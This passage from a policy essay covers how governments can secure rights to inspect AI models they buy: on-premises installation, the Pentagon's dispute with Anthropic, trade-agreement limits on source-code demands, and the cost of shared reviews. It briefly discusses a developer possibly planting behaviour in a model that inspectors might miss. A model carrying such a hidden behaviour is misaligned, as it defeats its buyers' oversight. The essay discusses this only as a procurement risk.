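| Public weights | These, plus models such as Llama, Qwen and Kimi K3.1 Pro | Nobody outside the developer can check the training data of most of them |
| Confidential inspection | Any model whose developer agrees | Reviewers' fees, delay and perhaps a higher price |

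Ticino's translators would therefore lose little under a strict rule, but an office that wanted a model to answer claimants or carry out long tasks would have to accept a weaker one.

### Installing a model without the right to examine it

A supplier may let a government run a closed-weight model on machines the supplier can't reach, but still not let anyone examine the model. For example, in a court case over the Pentagon's use of Claude, both sides came to accept that Anthropic has no access to the model once it is deployed in a national security system. That doesn't establish whether Pentagon staff may study its weights.

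The supplier can encrypt the weights so that only the program that runs the model can read them. The contract can also forbid agency staff from retraining the model or recording its activations. Under these restrictions, an agency could still keep claimants' letters on its own machines, ask the model as many test questions as it liked and prevent unannounced updates. But it could not use gradients to search for failures or let outside researchers study the weights.

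A contract that requires only "on-premises installation" therefore doesn't establish who may inspect the model or how. The agency needs a separate clause for that. It may not need the installation clause, since reviewers can work on the supplier's computers.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The US government has bargained hardest over what it may do with a model. Metz reports in *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* that Anthropic demanded assurances that the military would not use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for autonomous weapons, and that the government rejected any restrictions. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk, which lets it remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using Claude in defence work.

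The courts have so far reached different conclusions about the two laws the Pentagon relied on. In August a federal judge in California struck down one designation (Weinger, 2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On October 13 Anthropic asked for a rehearing. In November Morse thought the full court would probably grant one (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

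Inspection is relevant to one part of the dispute. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from performing some national security tasks. The Pentagon could reduce that risk by keeping a version it had approved and testing each new one before installing it. Studying the weights might also help, but inspectors can miss a planted behaviour. Even a perfect inspection would not have resolved the two sides' disagreement about surveillance and weapons.

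Anthropic risked its defence business in the dispute to keep two limits on use, but it agreed to let METR's evaluators work inside the company. Developers may therefore find it easier to accept inspection than to let a customer use the model for anything. But METR is not a customer, and the company might be less generous to a government department, which would want rights it could enforce.

### What trade agreements allow

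Many trade agreements forbid a government to demand source code from foreign companies as a condition of selling software in its country. Jones, Collins and colleagues (2024) explain in *AI Governance and the Future of Digital Trade Policy* that negotiators wanted to stop governments from acquiring foreign technology this way. The researchers doubt that the clauses help much, because the governments that force companies to disclose their technology have not signed them.

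Most agreements with such a clause exempt government purchasing, which leaves governments free to insist on inspectable code in what they buy. The United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) does so in its chapter on *Digital Trade* (2023). Canada's directive can therefore require departments to obtain the code of software they license from a US company, though Canada could not make the same company hand over its code as a condition of selling to private employers.

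The Pacific trade agreement CPTPP and the *Indonesia - United States Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2026) have the same exemption. The agreement between the EU and the UK instead exempts code that a company provides voluntarily on a commercial basis, for example in a public purchase. If a law demanded code in every public contract, a supplier might argue that the transfer wasn't voluntary, and the government could answer that suppliers don't have to bid.

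Jones and colleagues identify two gaps in the exemptions. The first appears when a government outsources a public service. If a council pays a company to run its housing office, for example, the company buys the software that ranks applicants. A rule requiring the company to obtain the code might not count as a rule about government purchasing.

The other gap is in long supply chains. If an agency buys a chatbot from a reseller that uses another company's model, the exemption may cover the agency's dealings with the reseller but not with the developer. The agency could make access a condition of its contract with the reseller and leave the reseller to find a developer that agrees, though that might reduce the number of bids.

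It is unclear whether these clauses protect weights. Jones and colleagues found that the agreements don't define source code and that computer scientists don't agree on a definition. The researchers think a tribunal could reasonably interpret the term to include learned models and even training data. That reading would make little difference to an exempt buyer, but it would matter to a regulator, which has no general exemption and must rely on narrower exceptions.

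Jones and colleagues report that the EU scaled back its plans for the AI Act to fit its trade commitments, which may help explain why authorities can demand source code only as a last resort. In *How India’s New Free Trade Agreement with the EU Limits AI Governance*, Kushe (2026) argues that India accepted tighter limits. Its authorities may seek code for investigations, inspections, court cases and some competition problems, but she sees no clear right to routine checks before a product goes on sale. The word "inspections" could be read more broadly than she reads it. If she is right, a purchasing contract is especially valuable wherever purchasing is exempt from these limits, because the buyer can ask to inspect the code before launch without waiting for a regulator to open a case.

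The exemptions could change. The United States withdrew its support for source code clauses in 2023, but its agreement with Indonesia contains one. According to White & Case's *USMCA 2026 Joint Review* (2026), the United States declined in July 2026 to extend USMCA, which remains in force with annual reviews but will expire in 2036 unless the three countries extend it.

ITIF's *USMCA Set the World's Digital Trade Standards Six Years Ago* (2026) proposes narrowing the purchasing exemption in a revised agreement. A government could use the exemption only if it showed that protecting sensitive information required storing data locally, and if the other two countries did not object. The think tank is mainly concerned with data storage, but a demand for source code would not meet this test. If negotiators adopted that wording, Canada might have to rewrite its directive.

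Trade secret law is less of an obstacle to confidential inspection. Under USMCA, giving code to a regulator for an investigation does not harm its status as a trade secret. A buyer's reviewers are not regulators, so they still need to sign a non-disclosure agreement. Suppliers may also worry that a journalist could obtain the code through a freedom of information request. That worry is reasonable, because Rotterdam released its trained model under freedom of information law. Before signing, the agency should explain what the law would let it withhold.

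### Who would do the inspecting?

Many agencies do not ask the right questions when they buy AI. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) analysed AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. Standard boilerplate made up 77% of the provisions, while 5.3% concerned transparency and 2.4% concerned fairness and accountability. The percentages are a crude measure because one well-written clause on inspection can be more useful than 20 vague ones. But the paper also concluded that many agencies were ill-equipped to evaluate the systems' performance or negotiate the price. Some of the contracts last a decade or more, so an agency may wait years to correct a bad one.

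How much skill an agency needs depends on the system. To check the benefit program from the first example, it needs a programmer and someone who knows the regulation, perhaps for a few days. AI can do some of the reading, as it did in the British hackathons, but someone must still check that it interpreted the law correctly. For the lone-parent risk score, the agency needs a statistician. To examine a language model's weights, it needs specialists whom AI companies are also trying to hire.

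Few agencies could justify a full review on their own. California's voting reviewers spent about 48 person-weeks on each system. At an assumed $5,000 per person-week, a review would cost $240,000, almost a quarter of the value of a typical state AI contract. The Federation of American Scientists examined more than 600 contracts and found a median value of about $1 million. If 20 agencies used the same product and shared the review, each would pay $12,000.

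American states already use cooperative purchasing, in which one state negotiates a contract and others adopt its terms. The Federation of American Scientists warns that this can lock many governments into the same weak contract, but a good inspection clause could spread just as widely. Reviewers would examine the shared product once, and each agency would then check its own settings and outcome data.

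National bodies such as AISI and CAISI could also do some of the work. They already test language models, but much of what they publish concerns hacking and other dangerous abilities. A benefits office would need them to test for wrong advice too, and to work with people who know benefit law.

Courts of audit are independent of the agency that bought the system, but they may lack programmers. They could hire a contractor for each review, as France's Cour des comptes did for Parcoursup. They usually review a system after it is in use, so their work can't replace a review before the agency signs the contract.

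A town with no reviewer of its own and no national body willing to help should not pay extra for immediate access to the weights. It could spend the money on tests and random checks instead, and keep a contractual right to bring in an inspector if those turn up something it can't explain.
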